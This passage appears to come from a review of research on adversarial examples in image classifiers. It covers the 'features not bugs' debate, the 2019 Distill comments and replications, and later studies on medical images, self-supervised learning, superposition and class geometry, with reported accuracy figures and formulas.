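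Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reproduced it using their own code. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted labels.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. They also trained networks adversarially to discourage the use of non-robust features, which lowered accuracy on PathMNIST from 88.55% to 76.08%. But the non-robust features helped only when the test images resembled the training images. When the researchers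 blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in similar ways, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the standard one 24.89%.

### Which dataset gives the stronger evidence

The random-target experiment may be flawed because PGD might add faint traces of the target class's robust features, such as a slight tint or a blurred outline. Engstrom and colleagues illustrated the problem with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels are uncorrelated with this feature, but if the attacker moves it by 0.1 towards each image's new label, the correlation becomes 0.1. A network that learns to use the feature from this small correlation will classify every real cat and dog correctly.

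The same leak does not help a network when the labels are shifted. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation between the feature and the new label starts at −1, and the attacker can raise it only to −0.9, so a network that relies on the feature will misclassify real images.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured the size of this effect. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten outputs, one per class, as features. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a short calculation can prove its robustness. Using only these ten features, Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled dataset and tested it on the original test set. Accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-target data and 6.81% after training on the shifted-label data.

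Robust features therefore explain part of the random-target result. Goh gave the share as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet accuracy. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, so robust features explain more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. Their share may be larger still, since a deep network could use robust features that a linear one cannot. The same doubt applies to the medical results of Mouton and colleagues, who used only random targets. On the shifted-label data, Goh's classifier did worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

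A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They rebuilt the shifted-label dataset, this time computing the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. Small changes seldom alter such a network's output, so these perturbations should add few useful non-robust features. The table shows how often the new networks gave a test image its true label, and how often they gave it the next class in the list.

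| Network used to compute the perturbations | True label | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the robust network, the new network learned to pair the visible content with the wrong labels, as a person would. It mostly learned the hidden patterns when the perturbations came from the standard network, even though the visible content was enough to predict every training label. How much it learns of each depends on the attack, however. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network gave the true label for 23.7% of test images and the next class for 40.4%. PGD may also make the hidden patterns stronger than they are in ordinary photographs, so these figures do not measure how much an ordinary network relies on them.

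The shifted-label result also answers Goh's objection to the definition. If the useful non-robust features were only mixtures of a robust signal and fragile noise, PGD would reverse the noise but leave the signal of the original class. A network trained on the shifted labels would then associate that signal with the wrong class and fail on real images. The network reached 43.7% accuracy on them, so at least some of the fragile features must be useful in themselves. Goh agreed that the experiment distinguishes the two cases, and noted that no concise definition yet does so.

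### Why adversarial examples transfer between networks

Useful non-robust features could also explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. If the features belong to the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one network will reverse them in the others. If so, a network's adversarial examples should most often fool the network designs that most readily learn its non-robust features.

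Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five designs: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They used a ResNet-50 to create a shifted-label dataset and trained each design on it. They measured how well each design had learned the ResNet-50's fragile features by its accuracy on the original test set, which ranged from about 25% to 50%. They then trained each design on the ordinary data and attacked it with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The attacks' success rates ranged from roughly 60% to 100% and were higher for designs that had learned more from the shifted-label data. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended class.

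Five designs are a small sample, and general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. As a further test, Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and networks trained on them learned almost nothing about the true labels.

### Two ways of measuring distance

To study fragile features mathematically, Ilyas and colleagues used the model described above, which has two normally distributed classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows N(yμ, Σ), where μ is the mean of the +1 class and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the data vary around each mean. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which divides by the variance.

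This amounts to using a distance measure that comes from the data. The Mahalanobis distance measures a change in each direction in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. If the standard deviations in two directions are 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.1 is a tenth of a unit in the first direction and a full unit in the second. Both shifts use the same amount of an attacker's ℓ2 budget, but the attacker gains more from the second.

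Their first theorem measures the damage. It lets the attacker make changes of any size but subtracts a penalty, weighted by a constant C, for larger ones. Up to a constant factor, the attack then adds this much to the model's loss:

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

Here d is the number of input values, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the expression is smallest when every direction has the same variance, and the two distance measures then agree up to scale. With two directions and C = 20, variances of 1 and 1 give an added loss of 0.22, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 3.05. The loss in this theorem measures how improbable an input is under the model, so the result concerns classification errors only indirectly.

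A second theorem describes adversarial training, in a slightly simplified version of the problem and for small budgets. The model still learns the true mean μ, but it replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

When the budget is very small, 1/λ is near zero and Σ_r is almost equal to Σ. As the budget grows, 1/λ tends to grow too. The identity matrix corresponds to the attacker's ℓ2 distance, so the learned distance measure blends the data's and the attacker's.

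The blend lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the earlier example with class means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), the most accurate classifier gets about 92% of ordinary inputs right, but only about 50% under an attack that can move each input by up to 0.2 in ℓ2 distance. With 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variances rise from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights on the two directions change from 1 and 10 to 0.84 and 0.73. Standard accuracy falls to about 86%, and robust accuracy rises to about 79%. The second direction helps separate the classes, but adversarial training relies on it less because a small perturbation can reverse it.

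## Features or bugs: the Distill discussion of 2019 and later tests

The experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in May 2019 drew wide attention and doubts about whether they would replicate. Three months later *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments on the paper with the team's replies. Some commenters had spent weeks repeating the experiments. In their overview of the discussion, Engstrom and colleagues reported no failed replications, even by commenters who had begun as sceptics. The participants therefore mostly debated why networks can learn from images that look mislabelled.

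In their replies, the original team (Engstrom and colleagues) contrasted two possible causes of adversarial examples. A network may rely on a pattern that does not help classify new photographs, which is a bug that better training might remove. Or an attacker may reverse a pattern that does help, in which case the network can be fragile because it has learned the data well.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

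Nakkiran argued that both causes are real and built adversarial examples that are purely bugs. An ordinary PGD attack can add real clues to the target class, such as a sky-blue tint when it turns a dog into a plane, and other networks respond to those clues too. To keep such clues out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points, and had the attack minimise

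L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the class the attacker wants, f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks and y is the correct class. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, and the second keeps the other networks predicting y.

Nakkiran then tested the attack on newly trained networks and built shifted-label datasets from the images it produced. The last two columns show how often a network trained on such a dataset assigned an ordinary test image its true label, and how often it assigned the next class in the list.

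| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | True label | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the network they were made to attack almost every time, but they rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

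A second construction produced adversarial examples from data with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 in each value, and one label in ten is wrong. A classifier that checks whether the image is dark or light withstands any change of less than 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped its answer on almost every test image.

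The cause is overfitting to the wrong labels. To fit a black image labelled "white", the network's output has to switch within the tiny distance between that image and other black ones, and an attacker can exploit such steep changes. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

Nakkiran noted that many readers had taken Ilyas and colleagues to mean that adversarial examples are never bugs, a reading the paper's title encourages. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not intended this. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so adversarial examples will not disappear when researchers fix the bugs. They added that Nakkiran's results fit their explanation of transfer.

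### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar effect without perturbing any images. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to relabel all 50,000 training images and discarded those it labelled correctly. The remaining 18,768 images all had wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

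Wallace attributed this to distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The inputs need not come from the same task. Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace considered the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues another case of distillation.

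Engstrom and colleagues accepted the comparison to distillation but thought it supported their view. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network trained on that label may learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which helps on real photographs. Distillation can improve accuracy on new photographs only if the first network passes on something useful for classifying them, and bugs are not useful for that.

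Engstrom and colleagues argued that Nakkiran's data disprove a stronger, more damaging form of the distillation idea, which holds that any large set of images whose labels match a network's outputs is enough to reconstruct that network, whatever the images contain. The attacked network's outputs match the labels on almost all of Nakkiran's images, yet training on those images does not reproduce the network.

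In Nakkiran's own test, a new network can fit the labels without learning anything from the perturbations, because the visible content of shifted-label data predicts every label. Crawford and colleagues ruled this out by using Nakkiran's attack with random targets, so that the visible content no longer predicts the label. The new network scored 11.3% on ordinary test images, about the same as guessing, compared with 62.0% when the perturbations came from ordinary PGD, so matching a network's outputs is not enough to copy it.

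Wallace's data also differs from the original shifted-label data in where the labels came from. Wallace's labels came from the first network, so they carried information about it. In the shifted-label data, a fixed rule set the labels, so the new network could learn from the first only through the perturbations.

### Other kinds of fragility

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer objected that research on adversarial examples was too narrow. They argued that networks rely on many superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change, whether or not an attacker changes them. A network can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes using images reduced to their finest detail, which look plain grey to a person. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine-grained noise but more sensitive to some changes that vary slowly across the image. In one case they cited, adversarial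 training reduced accuracy on fog-corrupted images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness to small pixel changes is only a small part of robustness. The effect of adversarial training on robustness to other changes seems to depend on the data and the type of change. Mouton and colleagues averaged over many kinds of image corruption and found that adversarial training helped on four of their five medical datasets. On OctMNIST, a set of eye scans, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 27.72% to 60.90% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.90% to 72.60%.

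Reiichiro Nakano's comment was about style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by matching a network's internal features. This works well with an older design called VGG and fails with an ordinary ResNet, but Nakano got it to work with an adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then found that VGG's early layers, which style transfer relies on, are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained network.

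### Whether the features help other kinds of learning

Ilyas and colleagues count a feature as useful if it correlates with the label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, set a higher standard, under which a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They built a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 by matching the representations of an adversarially trained and a standard network. They then trained networks on each version in three ways:

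- Contrastive learning gives altered copies of the same image similar representations.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion removes noise that the researchers have added.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. Across these methods and ordinary supervised learning, the lowest score was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

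The low score may partly reflect this test's bias against faint patterns. Images in the non-robust dataset mostly look like random pictures of other classes, and training without labels gives a network little incentive to encode a faint perturbation instead of the visible object.

Their transfer experiment avoids the problem because it attacks networks trained on ordinary images. Adversarial examples transferred well between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same design. The fragile features that a network learns therefore seem to depend on its training objective as well as on the data. This limits the 2019 claim without contradicting it, since Engstrom and colleagues had acknowledged that some networks might not learn a given useful feature.

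### Superposition

The feature account describes patterns in the data but doesn't explain how a network comes to depend on fragile ones. Li and Li (2024) proved in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that, for one type of structured data, a network mainly learns the non-robust feature under standard training, while adversarial training suppresses that feature and strengthens the robust one. Two other papers examine whether the cause lies in how networks store features.

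In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. This interference is small on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can raise any feature by 0.05. Raising the target alone changes its reading by 0.05. Raising the other 50 as well adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25.

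Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when each feature is active less often, so they varied this frequency across 30 networks. Vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Toy networks that they trained adversarially stored fewer features per dimension.

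Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so on ImageNet the researchers could test only the effect of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity by combining a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than that of a standard one, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition. But robust networks' activity may instead be easier to reconstruct because they keep less detail about each image. In the last stage, images altered by a PGD attack activated an average of 351 features, compared with 126 for clean images.

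If superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, it would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. The training would reduce superposition, and a network with less superposition can represent fewer features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition through the width of a narrow layer. In their toy task, each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and theory predicted their direction:

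δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The matrix W maps the input into the narrow layer, and w_t and w_s are the directions that represent the target class and the original class. The cosine similarity between this prediction and the perturbations PGD found was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. For random directions, it was about 0.

The toy networks also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way.

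Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of the eight classes it was not aimed at. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as stronger weight decay made the representation use fewer dimensions.

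The low figures matter because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool even though their last layer has ample room for ten classes. Overlap between classes in that layer therefore cannot be the main cause of their vulnerability, though overlap in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to the feature account. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause.

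The relabelled datasets are the hardest results to explain by superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. If a perturbation towards "dog" activated only unrelated features that happen to overlap with "dog", a new network would learn to link those features with dogs and gain nothing on real photographs, as happened with Nakkiran's examples. Ilyas and colleagues could reach 43.7% accuracy only if their perturbations contained something that real dogs also have. Superposition can explain why a faint pattern has a large effect, but the pattern must be useful because of something in the data.

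### The size of each class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they consider all possible images that a network assigns to it with over 90% confidence and estimate how many dimensions this set fills. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set fills about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, while real photographs of one class fill about 10. A set with that many dimensions comes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust network.

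The method of measurement may account for part of this relationship. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. A slight change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples remain almost as varied as the noise. The theory also does not explain why training on adversarial examples helps a network classify new photographs.

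### Sorting adversarial examples

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks use features and how often they use bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design. They scored each successful adversarial example by how much the four networks' average output changed from the original image, divided by the usual difference in output between photographs of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks' output also shifts to the new class, which Crawford and colleagues take as evidence of non-robust features. A score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network.

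The table gives the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.1. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters change slightly.

| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
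| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against a standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, but almost none were at the usual budget of 8/255. Bugs were also unstable. When Crawford and colleagues cropped, flipped or recoloured images made with Nakkiran's attack, the network went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Images made with ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time.

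SAM directly tests what happens when training removes bugs. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 8/255 accuracy was below 1% with or without SAM. The average change needed to reverse the network's features stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. As Engstrom and colleagues had predicted in 2019, a network with its bugs removed could still be attacked through its features.

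The score depends on the assumption that any perturbation that affects several networks uses features of the data. But in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks that exploited only interference transferred up to 98% of the time. Some of the attacks that Crawford and colleagues attribute to non-robust features could therefore be exploiting interference that the five networks share.
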